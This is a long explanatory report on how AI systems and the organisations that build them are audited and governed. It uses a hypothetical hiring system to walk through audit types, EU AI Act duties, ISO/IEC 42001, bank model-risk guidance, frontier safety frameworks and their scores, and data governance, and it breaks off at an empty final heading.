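# Model Auditing and Organisational Governance of AI Systems

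## What it means to audit an AI system or the organisation behind it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) reviews who uses such audits: regulators checking whether a system complies with the law, companies looking for faults in their own products, and outsiders deciding whether to deal with a company. Methods also vary. An auditor might send thousands of test queries to a website without asking permission, or spend weeks interviewing managers about who approved a release.

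### One hiring system and what an auditor could examine

Suppose an employer buys a hiring system from a vendor. Applicants submit a form and record an interview, the system scores them, and the human resources department invites the high scorers. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) worked through a very similar case in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a policy paper by a Tokyo study group of academics and practising auditors. Their list of things to examine starts with the trained model (program files, parameters, design documents) and the training data, which for a hiring system may include the records of past employees. It also includes the servers, the cameras that record the interviews, and whether anyone tells applicants that software is scoring them.

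Ema and colleagues would also have an auditor examine the organisations involved. The auditor would check whether the employer's management has a policy on AI and trains its staff to follow it. In the human resources department, the auditor would ask who decided which past candidates count as correct choices in the training data, whether more than one person checked those labels, and whether a recruiter actually takes over when the system cannot reach a decision. In the systems department, the auditor would ask who approves test plans and whether only versions above a set accuracy go live. If the vendor operates most of these controls, the audit has to cover the vendor too. This can be difficult because vendors subcontract, contracts may give the auditor no right to examine the subcontractors, and it may be unclear who pays.

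The labour market around the two companies also matters. Mökander retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil about a woman with a competitive CV who could not find work. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file, and many recruiters relied on the same vetting system. An audit of any one of those recruiters might have caught the error, but it would not have shown how many others had rejected her because of it.

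### Audit, evaluation, assurance, certification and conformity assessment

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is giving the hiring model a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. The result is evidence for an audit, but someone still has to compare it with a criterion, weigh it with other evidence and report a conclusion. Usage varies, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a system or of the organisation operating it. They also use "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, such as the vendor's claim that it deletes the interview recordings of rejected applicants.

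There is also some disagreement about what counts as a criterion. Mökander holds that an audit needs a baseline fixed in advance, whether a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) takes a looser approach, which includes both compliance audits, which compare a system with existing rules, and risk audits, which explore open-ended questions about how it might go wrong. A hiring system suits a compliance audit better than a general chatbot does, because discrimination law already covers hiring. Even so, the parties have to agree beforehand on what "fair" means, because some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and a system that meets one can fail another.

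Assurance is the justified confidence that an examination gives to people who rely on its conclusion, who here include the employer, the applicants and perhaps a court. How much confidence is justified depends on what the auditor examined and how thoroughly, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels. Ema and colleagues warn that people may think an audit established more than it did. For example, an auditor who finds the model too hard to assess may conclude only that the vendor's internal controls work, while the public takes the report to mean that the system is safe.

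Certification is narrower. A certification body attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and an accreditation body examines the certifiers. The vendor could hold a certificate for its management system, the documented cycle by which it sets policy and corrects faults. That certificate would provide useful evidence about how the vendor runs its development work, but rather little about whether this particular model ranks women below men.

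Conformity assessment is a legal procedure, familiar from European product safety law, for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Mökander and colleagues call the version that involves an independent third party "audits by another name". That name would be misleading for hiring software, because the vendor carries out the assessment itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes employment among the fields in which notified bodies, the outside assessors that EU member states designate, evaluate systems before deployment. The amended EU AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, does not support this. Its list of the system types for which a body can seek designation covers biometric systems and products under other EU safety laws, but does not include employment.

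All of these examinations require evidence. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the features of a system and the organisation behind it that make an independent assessment possible, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. If a vendor kept no record of which model version scored which applicant, no auditor can reconstruct past decisions.

### Who does the auditing, and how much they may see

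In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. The vendor might use its internal audit function, which reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as when the employer sends its own people, or a firm acting for it, to examine the vendor under their contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside both the organisation examined and its customers. New York City requires something of this kind from employers who use AI in hiring and promotion decisions. Mökander reports that under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the system no more than a year before the employer uses it.

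Internal auditors can see a great deal, but Mökander and colleagues warn of the risk of collusion and of managers who ignore findings that threaten the business. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share the results with anyone outside. External auditors are more credible but see less. Mökander and colleagues still conclude that large language models need external audits, and that these work best when the company cooperates. They contrast such collaborative audits with adversarial ones, in which outsiders probe a system without privileged access to expose harm.

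An auditor can have three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit applications to the hiring model and read the scores. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the design documents or a description of the training data. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the rest of its internals.

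These terms describe access to the model, but much of what an auditor needs to know in the hiring case is outside the model. An auditor who had all the weights still would not know whether recruiters ever overrule a low score. Mökander and colleagues therefore use a different scale, taken from earlier work by Koshiyama and others. It starts with publicly available information, moves up to the model itself, and ends with everything the developer has, including the training data and the organisation's internal processes. Brundage and colleagues likewise ask for governance records and staff interviews as well as model internals.

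### Auditing the technology, auditing the process

Mökander's main distinction is between technology-oriented and process-oriented audits. Technology-oriented audits examine how a system behaves by varying the inputs, observing the outputs and inferring what is going on inside. Process-oriented audits examine the company's governance structures and its quality management, meaning how it assembles data, trains staff, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards.

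A technology-oriented audit could show, without the vendor's consent, that the hiring model marks down applicants with career breaks, but it could not easily show why. A process-oriented audit might trace the fault to unrepresentative training data or to a test plan that never covered such applicants, but it requires the vendor to share its files, and a well-documented model can still be bad. Mökander observes that researchers in the two traditions seldom talk to each other, and argues that input-output testing should become part of a wider procedure. That seems right for the hiring model, since either audit alone would give the employer only part of the explanation.

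Large language models complicate the picture, because one company trains the model and others build products on it. Suppose the vendor's system runs on a language model from a third company. Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three layers:

- **Governance audits** examine the company that designs and distributes the language model, including its development processes, its incentives and its allocation of responsibilities.
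- **Model audits** examine the language model itself, after its initial training and before release.
- **Application audits** examine products built on the model, here the hiring system, and continue after deployment.

The scheme depends on results passing between the layers. Monitoring the hiring system after release requires planning, which a governance audit can check. Faults found in the application are reported back to the developer, which can correct the model or its own procedures.

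Mökander and colleagues reject the choice between auditing a language model and auditing its applications as a false dichotomy, in response to the objection that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. Some problems, such as where the training data came from, are easier to address upstream, and a vendor can learn from a model audit what the model is bad at before building on it. They acknowledge that their proposal is a blueprint. They set aside who should conduct the audits and what should happen after a bad result, and they note that empirical research had yet to establish how well governance measures for language models work. Their governance audits also cover technology providers rather than employers, so a recruiter's habits are examined only at the application layer, if at all. Ema and colleagues address this by treating the organisation that uses a system as something to audit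 in its own right.

### Where AI auditing came from

The oldest source of AI auditing is financial audit. The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it meant an official examination of oral accounts. Mökander dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Until the 1980s, auditors mostly checked past transactions against a fixed baseline. They then began to assess the processes that might produce future errors, and process-oriented AI audits are based on this later approach. Mökander also adopts Michael Power's observation in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the main function of a financial audit is to produce comfort.

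Banks contributed the practice of independent model validation. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks that people with no responsibility for building or using a model should validate it. These statistical models inform decisions about people and money, and they are much more like the hiring model than a set of accounts is.

Outside tests for discrimination tend to be adversarial, and the people who run them often want to provoke a reaction. A vendor that commissions an audit and a campaigner who runs one may use the same test on the same hiring model for opposite purposes. Outside tests draw on the "audit studies" that social scientists have run since the 1950s, in which they send out people or documents that differ in one characteristic and record how others respond. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan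 (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only whether the name sounded white or black. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers later applied the method to software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

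### The timetable of the EU AI Act

In Europe, many of the criteria will come from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems. The uses affected include employment, according to the National Law Review. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the August 2027 deadline, which comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

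| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 August 2027 | General deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

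Under the amended text, a system that the hiring vendor puts on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep an older, unchanged system for years without those duties applying to it.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses the formal powers when those are not enough.

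### Four positions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about where to focus. Some would govern the organisation, because they think sound policies, clear responsibilities and working controls prevent most failures before an audit. Others would test the model, because a system's behaviour is better evidence than the company's documents about it. Brundage and colleagues would have outsiders verify the company as a whole, with deep access to non-public information, because neither self-assessment nor isolated model tests can justify the trust that developers ask for. Some critics would examine the wider system, because policy, technology and society interact and can produce harms that no single organisation causes.

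## Governing AI through the organisation's own controls

One reason to govern the organisation is that it makes the decisions about the model. In the hiring example, the vendor chose the training data, set the accuracy that a version must reach and picked the release date. It will also decide whether to withdraw the model if it turns out to mark down applicants with career breaks. The vendor will also outlast the model, so a fault in how it approves releases will affect every later version.

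The argument is stronger for frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Findings about one model go out of date quickly, because outsiders keep finding new ways around its safeguards and its successor behaves differently. Findings about who has the authority to stop a release stay accurate for longer, since companies rarely change those arrangements. Some dangers also lie outside the model's behaviour. A model that refuses every dangerous request offers no protection against someone who steals its weights, and staff could misuse a powerful model months before its release.

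Model tests are still necessary, and Gomez and colleagues accept that these tests give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities. But a test protects people only if someone is required to run it and someone competent reads the result and can delay the release.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It is open to companies that develop AI and those that only use it. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle used in older standards on quality and information security. The hiring vendor would plan by setting an AI policy, assessing the risks of its system and its effects on applicants, and choosing controls. It would then operate those controls and keep records. To check them, it would monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review the findings. It would act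 by correcting what went wrong and removing the cause.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company does not have to adopt all of them, but it must compare its own controls with the list and explain in a statement of applicability which ones it includes or leaves out and why. Two certified vendors may therefore run different controls, so an employer choosing between them should ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

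A certificate covers the management system only within a stated scope, which may include one product line and omit another. It does not show that the hiring model is accurate or fair, because the standard sets no threshold for either and lets the company set its own objectives. A company with undemanding objectives could still be certified.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, for instance on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under that general standard, the first audit has two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then check whether staff have put the management system into practice. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

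### The NIST framework and two articles of the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. The framework sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and runs through the other three.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong.
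- **Measure** covers testing and tracking those risks, with help from people who did not build the system.
- **Manage** covers deciding what to do about the risks, including whether to go ahead at all.

In the hiring case, mapping might reveal that the employer also uses the system to screen internal promotions, a use the vendor never tested. Measuring would then require new tests, and a named manager would have to decide whether to suspend that use until the results came in.

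The EU AI Act makes comparable work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of the product. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, though the Act mostly leaves the choice of values to the provider.

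Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover, among other things, design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, the risk management process in Article 9, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Providers can scale the system to the size of their organisation, but they must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

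A vendor that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have much of this paperwork, but the certificate does not by itself establish compliance with Article 17. Under the Act, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows either harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write for the Act and the Commission cites in the Official Journal, or common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself. The standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

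### Three lines and the place of internal audit

All these schemes require someone to check whether the controls work, and the people who run the controls are badly placed to do it. Organisations usually address this with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line consists of the people who build and operate the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line consists of risk, compliance and security specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. At the hiring vendor, developers would test a new version, a second-line validation team would review the tests and could object, and internal auditors would later check whether that review takes place and has any effect.

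Companies have had internal auditors since the 1930s, and most listed companies and banks have them now. Gomez and colleagues ask how a frontier AI developer should set up an internal audit function. The question has some urgency because signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle the most serious risks, though they can decide how to organise it. Gomez and colleagues identify four choices and assess them using professional auditing standards and the governance literature.

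An audit can cover the model, the technical systems around it (access controls, logging, protection of the weights) or the governance above it (safety committees, release decisions, powers to override). Model-level work costs the most, delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest. Governance-level work costs the least, delays releases the least and stays current longest, but it provides less direct evidence about danger. Combining levels is expensive, though auditors may find at one level a weakness they missed at another. In each case, the head of internal audit proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

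**Sourcing.** An in-house team keeps secrets among fewer people, but its independence may be doubted. Outsourcing eases that doubt but shares secrets with more people. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an employee heads the function and brings in outside specialists as needed. The head can decide how much sensitive material each specialist sees.

Annual audits suit arrangements that seldom change, such as the board's role. But a company that releases several models a year could go through a whole generation of them between annual audits of its safeguards. More frequent audits keep up better but take time from the safety teams whose work they examine, so it makes sense to audit different subjects at different intervals.

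Developers can easily share policies and organisation charts with auditors. Auditors learn more from incident records and staff interviews, and more still from code, logs and evaluation results, but each extra person with access to a developer's infrastructure is a security risk. Possible compromises include tiers of access, time limits, and "clean rooms" in which auditors can read material without taking it away.

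### What banks now have to do

Advocates of internal controls often point to banks as the working precedent, especially the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. That text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), retains the central idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

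Under the new guidance, validators assess whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. Banks also keep an inventory of their models and consider the risk across all of them, since several models may depend on the same data or assumption. They validate models bought from vendors too, even when the vendor withholds the code. Internal auditors evaluate whether the validation is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies, generally without repeating the validation.

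The new guidance, however, is a weaker precedent for AI than its reputation suggests. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function, so the guidance gives less support for a separate validation department.

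A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content such as text, or that act with some autonomy) as too new and fast-changing. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a bank's credit-scoring model, but leaves the bank's chatbot to its general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy briefing, reports that the agencies plan to ask for public input on the excluded systems. SR 11-7 has been withdrawn and its successor excludes chatbots, so citing SR 11-7 as the model for governing them is out of date.

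### Testing one control

Suppose the hiring vendor requires a signed validation before every release, and it made 200 releases last year. An auditor picks 25 at random and finds that three have no signed validation, a failure rate of 12% in the sample.

The rate across all 200 could be quite different. By the exact binomial method, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 31%. If the true rate were below that range, a sample of 25 would turn up three or more gaps less than one time in forty, and if it were above, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. In numbers of releases, somewhere between about 6 and 60 went out without a sign-off. (The real range is slightly narrower, because the method ignores the fact that the auditor has already looked at an eighth of the releases.)

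That range is wide, but it may be enough for a decision. If the vendor's policy tolerates failures in 5% of releases, the auditor cannot prove that the true rate is higher, because 5% lies inside the interval. But the auditor also cannot tell the board to rely on the control, because the best estimate is more than twice the tolerated rate. Even if the auditor had found no gaps in 25 releases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take a sample of about 60 releases with no gaps.

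All of this concerns the control's operation, meaning whether people followed the procedure. Whether the sign-off would stop a bad release even if everyone followed the procedure depends on the control's design. It might not if the validator reports to the manager who wants the release, or if the form records only whether tests took place, not their results. The vendor could then have all 200 signatures and still release a model that ranks women below men. An auditor assesses design by reading the procedure, following one release from start to finish and asking what the validator saw and could have refused. Repeating a few of the validations would also help, since the 22 signatures in the sample show only that someone signed.

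The three gaps also show that the design evidently allows a release to go out without a signature. If software blocked unsigned versions, the vendor would depend less on staff remembering. The auditor should also find out why the signatures are missing. Someone may have lost the forms, or the three releases may have been urgent repairs. Under the bank guidance, an urgent need can justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. Three urgent releases handled this way would worry an auditor much less than three unsigned releases that nobody noticed.

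### What frontier safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers have written their own version of these controls, called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a published policy on how a company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The first appeared in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies that have published such a framework.

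Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a fairly typical example. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless someone takes precautions. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Staff test how close each new frontier model is to these levels before its first external release, though some small, low-risk models are exempt. They set an alert threshold somewhat below each level to allow for progress before the next assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually includes tighter security for the weights and safeguards on use. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

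Google DeepMind has considerable discretion in the last step, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may take into account that other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The three-sentence section on governance structure mentions clearly defined responsibilities and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but does not name the body that can stop a release. The company also commits to reviewing the framework, and its own adherence to it, at least once a year.

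Companies also set different thresholds for severe or catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an advocacy organisation has outside experts grade AI companies, compares their definitions. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold is more than fifty deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, in the framework it wrote for legal compliance, but its main policy reserves "catastrophic" for far more extreme outcomes. An auditor who held each company to its own framework would therefore apply quite different standards.

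These frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office. Vague wording makes the frameworks harder to enforce, because a regulator will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

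### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency.

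Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was largest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that other industries already have mature governance practices that most AI companies have not adopted, whereas good methods for analysing frontier risks may not exist yet. If that is right, companies could improve soonest in governance.

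Audit was among the weak points. The table gives the scores of eight companies. The other four (Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver) all scored 0% on internal audit.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | Independent internal audit under general company rules |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | Internal compliance audits; annual external audits |
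| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Roughly annual outside review of procedure |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | Review by unnamed governance bodies |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | Regular review of its own adherence |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | Outside security testing |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Several of these commitments address how controls operate more than how they are designed. Anthropic limited its outside reviews to whether it followed its procedures, excluding the quality of the results. G42's internal audits likewise check compliance with its policy. The boundaries between the three lines are also blurred. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves training and release decisions and oversees how the company applies the policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to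 the first or second line.

The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues did the assessment at SaferAI, which they disclose helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and first on external audit. They also scored documents rather than practices, so a company with thorough internal audits that it never mentions would get 0%, while one that promises audits and then hires a weak auditor would do well. They acknowledge both problems.

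Some of the scores are also out of date. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and by then three of the twelve companies had issued new versions:

- **Anthropic** was on version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2.
- **Google DeepMind** had moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding a lower tier of capability levels and the short description of its governance.
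- **Meta** had published a second version on 7 April 2026, under the new name Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's framework were still the 2025 versions. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company documents, also lists a separate OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The Index does not cover the other seven companies.

The new versions withdrew some commitments to pause but did little about audit. The Index's reviewers credited Anthropic with outside checks on procedure and external review of its risk reports. These reports, published every three to six months, explain Anthropic's decisions to continue development, so reviewing them could extend scrutiny to the substance of its judgements. The reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework, and the Index recommended that Meta establish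 one.

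## Governing the data that models learn from

Faults in the data are cheaper to fix before the company pays to train a model than at the sign-off before release. If past recruiters undervalued women and a vendor trains a hiring model on their decisions, the model will probably undervalue women too. Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified gender biases in the tech industry, as Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues recall in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018).

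A fault caused by bad data is hard to remove after training because each training example slightly adjusts weights throughout the model, so nobody can find and delete the influence of a single record. The vendor can filter the model's outputs, but this leaves the fault in place. It can also try "machine unlearning", a family of techniques for cancelling the effect of chosen examples, but it is difficult to verify that they worked. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data. This may take a day for a small hiring model, but it is extremely expensive for a frontier model, and by then other companies may have built products on the faulty version.

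### From source to deletion

Suppose the hiring vendor trains a model on 60,000 past applications. Some came from client employers, some from a data broker and some from a public collection of résumés scraped from the web.

An auditor would first ask for an inventory of sources, with the date and version of each, and for the licences or contracts themselves. A licence may allow research but not commercial use. It may cover only copyright, which does not settle whether the people in the résumés agreed to have their data used.

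The applicants sent in their details to get a job, and EU data protection law requires a legal basis for reusing those details to train software, such as consent or the company's legitimate interests. The auditor would want to see the notice that applicants received, the vendor's written assessment of its legal basis and, if it relies on consent, a log of consents and withdrawals. The AI Act lets developers reuse personal data collected for other purposes in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority. But the areas where this is allowed, as listed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, range from public health to public administration and do not include private hiring.

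Next, someone labels each application as suitable or unsuitable. The auditor would ask for the labelling instructions, the labellers' qualifications and how often two labellers agreed on the same application. High agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are correct, because two labellers may share a prejudice. Later job performance would be a useful check, but the employer can observe it only for the people it hired.

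The vendor then checks for duplicates, errors and missing fields, and compares the people in the data with those who will use the system. The auditor would ask for the results and a list of what the vendor removed. Deleting "incomplete" work histories, for example, could remove most applicants with career breaks.

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and every change made to it before it reached the model. Engineers often store it as a graph that links each version of a dataset to the operation that produced it. If records a vendor bought from a data broker turn out to be unlawful, the vendor can use the graph to find every model trained on them. An auditor could test the lineage by choosing one released model and asking the vendor to rebuild its exact training set.

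Access control needs a list of who may read or change the data, and logs of who did. The logs matter for tampering as well as leaks, since anyone who can alter the labels can change what the model learns.

To check deletion, the auditor would ask for the retention schedule, then pick an applicant who requested erasure and look for that person's record in the working files, the backups and any dataset derived from them. Even if the record is gone from all of these, the model may still have memorised it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, grade such memorisation more strictly than leaks of data that a user typed in, because users have some idea of what they exposed and people in the training data have none. They give the worst severity rating once testers can extract personal training data in 30% of attempts, compared with 60% for typed-in data. They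 describe these thresholds as a first calibration.

### Datasheets for datasets

A lineage graph records what engineers did to the data but not why. To document the reasons, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which accompanies a dataset as a specification sheet accompanies an electronic component. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in the datasheet, covering why the dataset was created, its composition, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The hiring vendor would have to state who paid for the data, whether the applications are a sample of a larger set, whether applicants can revoke consent, and which tasks the data do not suit.

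Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these came in one block, so the researchers spread them across the stages in the final version. On lawyers' advice, they also ask for relevant facts rather than whether the company complies with the law. They discourage yes/no answers, and they oppose automating the questions because they want the dataset's creators to stop and think.

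*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would bar training datasets from a company's registry unless they have a datasheet. This is a useful control, but a datasheet contains only what its creators wrote. Gebru and colleagues state that it does not prove a dataset's composition, so an auditor still has to check it against the data. Datasheets also take time to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for three popular datasets and proposes shorter "data briefs" for wider use.

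### Article 10 and a representativeness check

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will make much of this a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for hiring systems. Providers must manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their training, validation and test data, examine the data for bias, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" (the Act sets no numerical threshold) and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system is used, so a vendor that trained on German job applications would have more work to do before selling in Portugal.

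Suppose the vendor tests its model on 2,000 applications and compares them with everyone who applies for these jobs.

| Group | Share of all applicants | Test records | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 55 | 50% | 1,010 | 50.5% |
| Women under 55 | 44% | 872 | 43.6% |
| Men 55 and over | 4% | 78 | 3.9% |
| Women 55 and over | 2% | 40 | 2.0% |

The counts match the expected ones very closely. A chi-squared test, which measures how far they differ, gives 0.22, and only a value above 7.8 would suggest a real mismatch at the usual 5% level.

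Now suppose the vendor wants to know how often the model rejects qualified people. Assessors judge a quarter of each group qualified, 500 people in total, and the model rejects 50 of them. The rejection rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5% to 13%. But only 10 of the qualified people are women aged 55 and over. If the model rejects two of them, their rate is 20%, with an interval of 2.5% to 56%. The model could be rejecting qualified older women a quarter as often as qualified applicants overall, or more than five times as often.

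To measure a rate near 10% to within five percentage points, the vendor would need about 140 qualified older women, which at these proportions means collecting some 28,000 applications. It would be much cheaper to seek out 560 older women, test the model on them separately, and weight the groups back to their real shares when calculating overall results. An auditor should ask for the number of people behind each error rate, since percentages of the whole dataset can hide that a group is too small to measure accurately.

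### Sensitive data for bias tests

EU data protection law gives its strictest protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or sex. A vendor can therefore check whether its model disadvantages applicants because of their age or sex, but it may have no lawful way to find out which applicants are disabled in order to run the same check for disability.

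The original Article 10(5) made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from third parties, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it. That record is the obvious one for an auditor to request.

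The AI Omnibus changed the location and scope of this exception. Before the final vote, the legislative tracker BILL listed the deletion of Article 10(5) and the addition of Article 4a. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that Article 4a allows such processing on an exceptional basis. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the legal basis as extended but still limited to what is strictly necessary. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for that limit in January 2026, along with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, nevertheless argues that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on this data.

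The vendor could check the model while holding less demographic data. It could invite applicants to volunteer the information, or have a separate body hold it and return only error rates by group. It could also send the model pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, as in the résumé experiments, though these show only how the model responds to that detail. Sometimes aggregate figures exist. Gebru and colleagues give the example of the Enron email collection, where researchers know the make-up of the workforce but not the demographics of each employee. Such figures help to check whether the data is representative, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for each group.

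### What audits of existing datasets found

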